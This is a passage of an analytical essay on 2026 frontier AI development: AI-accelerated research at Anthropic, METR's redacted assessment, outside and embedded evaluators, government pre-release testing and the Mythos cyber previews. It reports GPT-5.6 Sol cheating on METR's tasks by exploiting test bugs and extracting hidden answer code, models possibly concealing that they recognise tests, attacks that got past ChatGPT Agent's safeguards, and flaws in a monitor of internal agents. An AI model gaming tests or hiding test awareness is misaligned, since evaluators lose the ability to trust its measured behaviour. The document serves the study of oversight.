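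The estimate is still fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Many scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also near the maximum, and good results on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. METR had no obvious stake in finding an acceleration, though, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial one.

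The argument about internal use depends on the cause of the acceleration as much as its speed. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but not better ideas, data or hiring.

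Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for crediting AI were among the removed material. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. The public can therefore inspect some of the evidence that models are improving faster, but hardly any of the evidence that internal use is the cause. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it.

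### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than compute or other inputs.

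Anthropic's position changed considerably in 2026. In April it wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the model's gains were above the earlier trend but had causes other than AI-accelerated research, and that it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Describing that figure as less than two is accurate, but it left readers with the wrong impression.

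METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

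Cotra thinks METR's findings are observed evidence that the company had already crossed the line. That would mean internal use has already doubled, or nearly doubled, the pace of progress there. Anthropic holds that it has good reason to expect this but has not yet seen it.

### How much faster staff would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of the staff, as Cotra shows with a simple model. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and on how efficiently the developer's methods use that compute. AI assistance speeds up only the improvement of the methods. If methods normally supply a share *s* of progress, and AI makes them improve *m* times as fast while compute grows as before, overall progress goes at

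1 + *s*(*m* − 1)

times its old speed. For that to equal 2 when *s* is between a half and two thirds, *m* must be between 3 and 2.5, which is the range Cotra gives.

Better methods in turn need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, methods improve only √*u* times as fast when labour is *u* times as fast. Cotra takes the speedup in methods, *m*, to be about 2 to 3, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI, so *u* is about 4 to 9. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, and Cotra's final guess is that labour must now be about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

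The two figures agree better than one might expect, but neither is strong evidence for the other. Self-reports have often been unreliable, and the model gives a figure of ten only if one accepts METR's doubling. Someone who doesn't believe in a tenfold gain in labour could run the calculation backwards and conclude that AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### What six weeks of internal use might be worth

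The following figures are an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose staff use a new model for six weeks, about as long as Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it, and that research as a whole goes 1.5 times as fast as it would without the model. They make nine weeks' worth of progress in six, a gain of three weeks. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, that is

3 ÷ 52 × 14 ≈ 0.8 points.

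By the earlier formula for head starts, the next model arrives about two weeks sooner.

The result depends heavily on what becomes 1.5 times as fast. If only the staff do, Cotra's formulas give an overall speed of 1.11 to 1.15 times the old rate, and the gain shrinks to less than a week. METR's estimates suggest a larger speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

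| Assumption | Extra progress in six weeks | Points on the index |
|---|---|---|
| All research goes 1.5 times as fast | 3 weeks | 0.8 |
| Only the staff go 1.5 times as fast | Under 1 week | 0.2 |
| METR's 1.9, with 80% credited to AI | About 4 weeks | 1.2 |

All three gains are well within the index's margin of error and smaller than Fable 5.2's five-point lead. Six weeks of internal use produces a modest advance by this measure, but a company that used a model only internally for a year, at the same 1.5-fold speed, would gain about seven points.

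### Replies to the argument

A developer might use a model internally only for safety research, which would weaken the link between internal use and the next model's capability. OpenAI seems to have done something like this with Voice Engine, using the first prototype for alignment and safety research and to design safeguards. But work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too, so safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Outsiders also can't currently confirm how a developer divides its work between the two. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. In any case, nobody suggests that Anthropic confined Mythos Preview to safety work.

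A more serious problem is that the speed-up is hard to attribute to any one model. METR compared two periods, and the faster one began in October 2025, four months before staff had Mythos Preview. Without the new model, staff would still have had the previous one. If the old model already made research 1.3 times as fast and the new one makes it 1.5 times as fast, the new model adds only the difference, which over six weeks is 1.2 weeks of progress, or about 0.3 points.

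Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April, shows no sign that Mythos Preview made staff much faster. By the company's calculation, Opus 4.7 is about one point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview is nearly six points above it. This is a weak test, because the two models came out so close together that there was little time for any help to show.

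Small contributions can still add up. Internal use of each model might move the frontier by less than a point, and the company could still end the year well ahead of where it would have been without AI. The small size of each contribution is therefore a stronger argument against crediting the advance to a particular model than against placing it at the internal stage.

Compute may also be the bottleneck. Researchers with ten times as many ideas gain little if they have to wait for machines to test them on. Cotra's model allows for this, which is why doubling progress in it takes such a large gain in labour. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. The company's enormous spending on compute suggests that it does not expect faster staff to substitute for more machines.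 METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025, but compute could still limit how much AI assistance speeds up research.

METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". For now, internal use advances the frontier by making good researchers faster, so its effect depends on who they are and what they work on.

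### What companies disclose

The public learned most of what it knows about internal use at Anthropic late. Six weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, the company disclosed the start date in a system card, which it might not have written if it had kept the model internal. Its policy requires a published discussion when it *releases* a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. People came to disagree about whether giving a model to partners or staff should also trigger that requirement, and laws differ on the same point.

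OpenAI has described the evaluation a model must pass before internal use. It also let METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Proposals for better reporting differ mainly in who would get the information. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on a set of topics that includes usage. Anthropic has already published a good deal about usage, namely its code and R&D shares, but only after the fact and in measures it chose itself. METR recommended in May that the company survey more of its staff with better questions and publish other evidence that would give earlier warning. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion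 that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to demand the full METR report.

Stix and colleagues propose a system card for each model before internal use begins, shared with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies but not the public. Inside the company, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team would supervise decisions about internal use, and a written policy would limit who may use which model for what. In exchange for openness, a government might offer a developer energy or better security.

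The case for restricting who sees detailed accounts of internal use has become stronger. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but it may well be true. A detailed public account of how a developer speeds up its research would teach rivals to do the same, and could advance the frontier more than six weeks of internal use did.

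## Outside evaluators and government testers

Outsiders who only evaluate a model and keep their findings confidential do not advance the frontier in any of the five senses. How closely real testers fit this description depends mostly on what they receive and what their contracts allow.

### What testers receive

A tester may get the version intended for release, an earlier checkpoint, or a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's approach. By default, OpenAI gives testers models that are ready for the public, and it gives deeper access when a question requires it. For GPT-5, outside organisations worked with early checkpoints. Testers in cybersecurity and biology had the model both with and without its safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who gets past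 it. Several other testers could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. That text can expose sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test.

The length of access varies considerably. In 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 red teamers a series of GPT-4o snapshots between early March and late June. For o3, a year later, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

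OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, may use confidential information only for their work for OpenAI, and need written approval before they publish. The outputs of a non-public model are confidential, and a model is non-public until OpenAI releases it to the general public, so a model that twenty partners use every day would still count as non-public. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts results from the generally available version of a model. Testers can therefore say most about models that everybody can already examine, while what they learn about a model that never leaves the company may stay secret for years.

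### Red teamers, evaluators and institutes

Three kinds of tester differ in what they are for and in what they may tell the public.

| | Hired red teamers | Independent evaluators | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find ways round particular safeguards | Measure an ability or a risk by their own methods | Assess risks to security and public safety |
| Usual access | Successive snapshots, through the developer's tools | Checkpoints, often with fewer safeguards and visible reasoning | Models before and after release, sometimes with non-public tools |
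| Publication | The developer reports the results | Their own reports, after the developer's review | Some reports of their own; developers summarise other findings |

Some testers don't fit well into any of the columns. OpenAI also asks subject-matter experts to try out biological scenarios on a version of the model that never refuses, and to score how much it would help a novice. When OpenAI published open-weight models, it asked outsiders to review its methods for estimating the worst an attacker could do with the models, because few organisations could have run the experiments themselves.

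Payment is an imperfect guide to which groups are independent. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their findings, and some decline. METR accepts no payment but does take free access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Of the fifteen model evaluations listed there, METR carried out twelve in partnership with the developer. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator can test a released model without anyone's permission but needs the developer's cooperation to get access before release.

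### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

One of those twelve evaluations covers OpenAI's strongest GPT-5.6 model. METR (2026) published it on 26 June, about two weeks before the public could use the model. METR had API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, could read the raw chain of thought, and received OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire.

It set out to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

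METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
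|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D. METR based these conclusions on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and its own measurement contributed little. The conclusions may well be right, since Epoch AI's index later put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below Fable 5.

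METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, and that the company could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports no change that it considered problematic. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

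Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also had early access. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Either the new model is worse at recognizing tests, or it recognizes them but doesn't mention them. It is hard to tell which from the final checkpoint or its chain of thought.

### Evaluators inside the companies

That uncertainty is one reason to give evaluators earlier access and show them more than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release, and that many depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. METR tried an earlier schedule for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google,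 Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, whether or not a release was near. In the middle of that period, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely without the public knowing.

In the autumn two companies went further and gave evaluators workspace in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, but outsiders can examine this material and share their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff also have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

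Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them. This right is narrower than the one it had over METR's assessment of AI R&D that same autumn, when it could remove any non-public information and removed most of the best evidence. How much narrower depends on the categories, because if one covers whatever might help competitors, Anthropic could again remove much the same material.

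On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* of 16 November then set out agreements with four organisations, each with its own task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six people from Apollo to spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

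OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one internal-only, and can ask for more, which OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though an unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research may not publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

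Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and OpenAI's voluntary participation, but judges that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than promised, which seems correct. In OpenAI's defence, it presents the programme as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Evaluators at both companies can also tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions, so the public will at least know where evidence is missing.

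The ban on publishing about internal-only models matters most here, because internal use is when a model speeds up its developer's research. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but cannot tell the public what it finds. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research will also get selected unreleased models and will publish a report covering internal use, so outsiders may learn more from that.

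### Government testing in the United States and Britain

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with it in 2024, and both have since renegotiated them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release and to do related research.

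Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes this as a more institutionalised role for government than the American framework, although both are voluntary.

Both bodies evaluate AI systems and help developers find weaknesses to fix. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web, and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The British institute had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse weekly since May 2025, with access to non-public tools.

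### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave US government testing a place in the stages leading to a model's public release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes two main parts for developers. First, federal agencies had until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Second, agencies had until the same date to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help the government choose partners for early access.

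The government has access for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", so the period is counted back from that release, not from public launch. Summaries often omit this detail. Morrison Foerster's own introduction uses the phrase "before deployment", and journalists wrote of 30 days before broader release.

For Mythos Preview, the wording determines when government access would have had to begin. Customers were using the model by 26 March, so a full 30 days of government access before then would have had to begin by 24 February, the day Anthropic opened the model to its staff. If the 30 days were counted back from the general release of Fable 5 on 9 June, access could have begun on 10 May, when partners had been using a model of the same class for more than six weeks.

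The word "other" suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner and not only an inspector. The order's timetable depends on release to somebody, so it never applies to a model that a developer keeps for its own staff. Such a developer could still volunteer the model, but the timetable wouldn't prompt it to.

The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models. Levi and colleagues point out that companies that don't take part could still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. This gives companies that sell to the government a considerable incentive to participate.

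### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the framework in August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* (Conner, 2026) listed several unsettled points, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could directly affect Britain's institute.

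Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about White House briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. Officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible.

Excluding open models is odd in terms of risk. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a test just before release is the last one that could change the outcome. The exclusion matters less while open models trail the best closed ones, because the government will usually have tested a closed model of similar strength some months earlier.

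Asking for near-release versions makes the results more relevant to what customers will get. But the government then tends to see a model after everyone else who can affect it, when the company's staff may already have used earlier versions for weeks.

Axios reports that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", the models would be kept in high-security environments, and logs would record who used them. It isn't clear whose employees these are, but they are much more likely to be the government's than the developer's, because the order is concerned with protecting models while the government has them. The rule would then be an ordinary precaution that fits the order's demand for protections against "insider risk". If the employees are the developer's, the framework would interrupt internal use for up to 30 days and so slow the developer's research, which would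 make it the most far-reaching rule of its kind.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government first tried to hold back a launch before any framework existed. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, including in meetings between Altman and the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

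Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed the model with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

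The preview began that Friday, 26 June, with about 20 companies. OpenAI says it shared the partners' names with the government, while *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance, and that in practice OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. It accepted the restriction as the quickest way to a broad release.

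OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework, because the model found the beginnings of an exploit in tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. The company did not think the model dangerous enough to withhold. It had already used 700,000 hours of computing on automated attacks against its safeguards, and planned two more weeks of attacks by people during the preview.

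The model received clearance in July. OpenAI published the full system card and made the model publicly available on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. The preview had lasted 13 days.

Critics called this a de facto licensing system. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, described it as informal licensing without consistent rules. Their description contradicts the order's text but fits what happened. A cabinet secretary wanted OpenAI to get approval, and the company waited for it, having just seen the government use export controls to force Anthropic's best models offline. OpenAI could have refused, but few companies would take that risk.

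In terms of the frontier, the only effect of the 13 days was that the public got GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities later than it otherwise might have. The model already existed, OpenAI's staff could use it, and rivals knew about it from the announcement.

### Whether testing advances the frontier

There is a strong case that testing does not advance the frontier. Testers measure a model that already exists. They are few and produce only a report about it, and contracts like OpenAI's forbid them to use what they learn for anything else. Without them, the model would be just as capable and the developer's staff would use it just as much.

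Testing before release can hold back the frontier for customers, who wait while the developer's engineers keep using the new model. The best released models have recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch's index, or about 1.2 points over a 30-day review. Such a review therefore slows capability in use without slowing research capacity, and it lengthens the time in which only the developer benefits from the model.

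The most serious complication is that developers act on what testers find, as they are supposed to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reproducing each reported way around the safeguards, fixing the gap and testing again. Such repairs can make a model releasable without making it more capable. A flaw that the developer finds by itself at the last moment might delay a launch by two weeks. If a tester's report lets the developer fix it in a day instead, the public gets the model almost two weeks sooner, and the tester has advanced capability in use by making the model safer.

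Some feedback also influences the next model. A model that cheats on coding tasks is untrustworthy and worse at programming than its scores would indicate, so a developer that trains out the cheating may get a more useful product. METR's findings about GPT-5.6 Sol could help OpenAI in this way. Goodfire's work will help more directly, because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers and its tasks include debugging training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this work looks a lot like contract work, which would make it a form of internal use. A developer with hundreds of researchers probably gains little from a handful of visitors unless they have a skill it lacks. Goodfire's researchers may have one, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

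METR's time horizons are among the best-known measures of AI progress, and competitors learn from a long one what is possible and how far behind they are. But most published scores appear around the time of release, when competitors can test the model themselves. They learned more from the announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol than from its estimated time horizon of somewhere between 11 and 270 hours.

Leaks could do more damage, and the risk grows with the depth of access. An outsider who uses a model through an API cannot copy its weights, but embedded assessors at OpenAI may see source code and training data, which would teach a rival far more than any number of the model's answers. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what it writes. It teaches staff not to confirm even that they *lack* access to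 a model, since ruling out some models hints at which ones they can access. It also warns them that bets on public prediction markets can easily reveal confidential information. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, which suggests that these precautions are needed.

Some testers are less careful. Anthropic imposed security requirements on outside evaluators when it resumed external cybersecurity testing after incidents involving Claude, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Government review may add another target for thieves if the high-security environments in the August framework are to hold copies of the weights.

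Finally, a government can also be a customer for the models it tests, or help others obtain them. The NSA helps protect American networks and spies on foreign ones, and a model that finds software flaws is valuable for both. Executive Order 14409 requires limits on use while the government has early access. It also directs officials to help agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals obtain cybersecurity services that include covered frontier models.

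### When a tester becomes a user

How someone uses a model's answers is a better guide than their job title to whether they are testing the model or using it to get work done. For example, a person who asks a model to find flaws in a piece of software is testing it if the answer matters only as evidence about the model. If the answer would be just as valuable coming from a human expert, the person is using the model for work.

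Running a model on test software with planted flaws is clearly testing, while running it on an agency's own network is clearly use. Real software is harder to classify, because an evaluator who discovers an unknown flaw in a web browser learns about both the model and the browser. Reporting the flaw to the browser's maker is a use of the model's capability, though a small one that few people would want to prevent. Searching a thousand programs in order to report their flaws would be the same work the Glasswing partners did, even if the contract called it testing.

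By this standard, METR is occasionally a user. It uses the tokens that companies give it for "evaluations, research, and engineering", and at Anthropic it used most of them to analyse data. The quantities are tiny compared with a company's internal use, and the work is about AI risk, but a model that saves an evaluator a week of data analysis has still done useful work for someone outside the company.

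The standard does not cover people who improve the model. A red teamer whose attacks become training data, or an assessor who finds the fault in a training run, helps the developer without taking away anything useful. Such people advance research capacity to the extent that they speed up the next model, much as a new employee would. They do so through their own labour, which they would contribute even if they never typed a request into the model.

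Government agencies are the hardest testers to classify because the evidence is secret. An NSA analyst is testing a model when they run it against a copy of a foreign government's software to measure the model's cyber skill. If the agency keeps an exploit the model finds and later uses it, the test has become an operation, and the model has given someone outside the company an ability they may not have had before. Whether the order's limits on use forbid this depends on a framework the White House has not published and benchmarks it has classified.

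## Partner previews, trusted access and general release

The organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to repair software, so the frontier, in the sense of capability in use, could now advance. How much this access advances the frontier depends on who has the model, what tasks they can use it for and which safeguards apply. Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices on all three in 2026.

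### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so they could scan their own code and open-source code.

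The purpose was defensive, to help the people responsible for software find its flaws before attackers did. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and some of their models to end up with people who would misuse them. Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

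Anthropic paid for most of the early work through usage credits. At the later price of $125 per million output tokens, the promised $100 million in credits would buy at most 800 billion output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over fifteen countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each had to meet security requirements first, and that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how well they fit these criteria. Axios'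 *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place.

On 6 October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to the "Specialized Access" tier of its Cyber Verification Program. After six months, the partner preview had turned into trusted access for largely the same users.

### What the partners found

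By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

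The thoroughness of the search may again explain part of these totals, but Mozilla's figures allow a better comparison. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from beginning to end.

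Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. If the rest are similar, the total would be

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,900

serious flaws. The model therefore overstated the severity of many flaws but seldom invented one.

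Fixing them went much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75, or 14%, of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted, but several maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Patching was easier for companies that repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for scanning and fixing code, customers used it with the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

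In April, outsiders could find flaws that they could not have found in February, at least not as quickly. But security improved less than the ability to find flaws. A model can greatly advance capability in use on one step of a job while the result still depends on people doing the next step.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online chat group reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with a guess about the model's location. They used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to PYMNTS's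 *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its outside vendors or affected its own systems.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group copied the model's weights. Anthropic could therefore cut the intruders off, which it could not have done if they had stolen the weights. The frontier advanced for them in the sense of capability in use, without the purpose limits that the partners had accepted. The length of their access also suggests that a developer may find it hard to monitor a preview, even after announcing that it will.

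David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports this. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at one in a thousand (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance is about 26% for 300 people and 95% for 3,000. The chance depends on how many people have access, and a list of 50 organisations can make that number look smaller than it is. In this case, however, access came through one of Anthropic's own vendors, so a shorter list of partners might not have prevented it.

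Lindner also concluded that if a random chat group could get access to the model, China had already done so. This is a guess, because although state intelligence services have more skill than a chat group, no public evidence shows that one of them used the model.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had begun its own cybersecurity programme two months before Glasswing, announcing it on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A request to find vulnerabilities in code might come from the code's owner or from an attacker, and safeguards that stop the attacker also obstruct the owner. Under the programme, people who verified their identity would therefore meet fewer refusals, and teams that needed still more access could apply to an invitation-only programme.

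On 14 April OpenAI expanded its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for security work and fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for deciding who gets access by objective criteria such as identity checks, which a company can largely automate, rather than case by case. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

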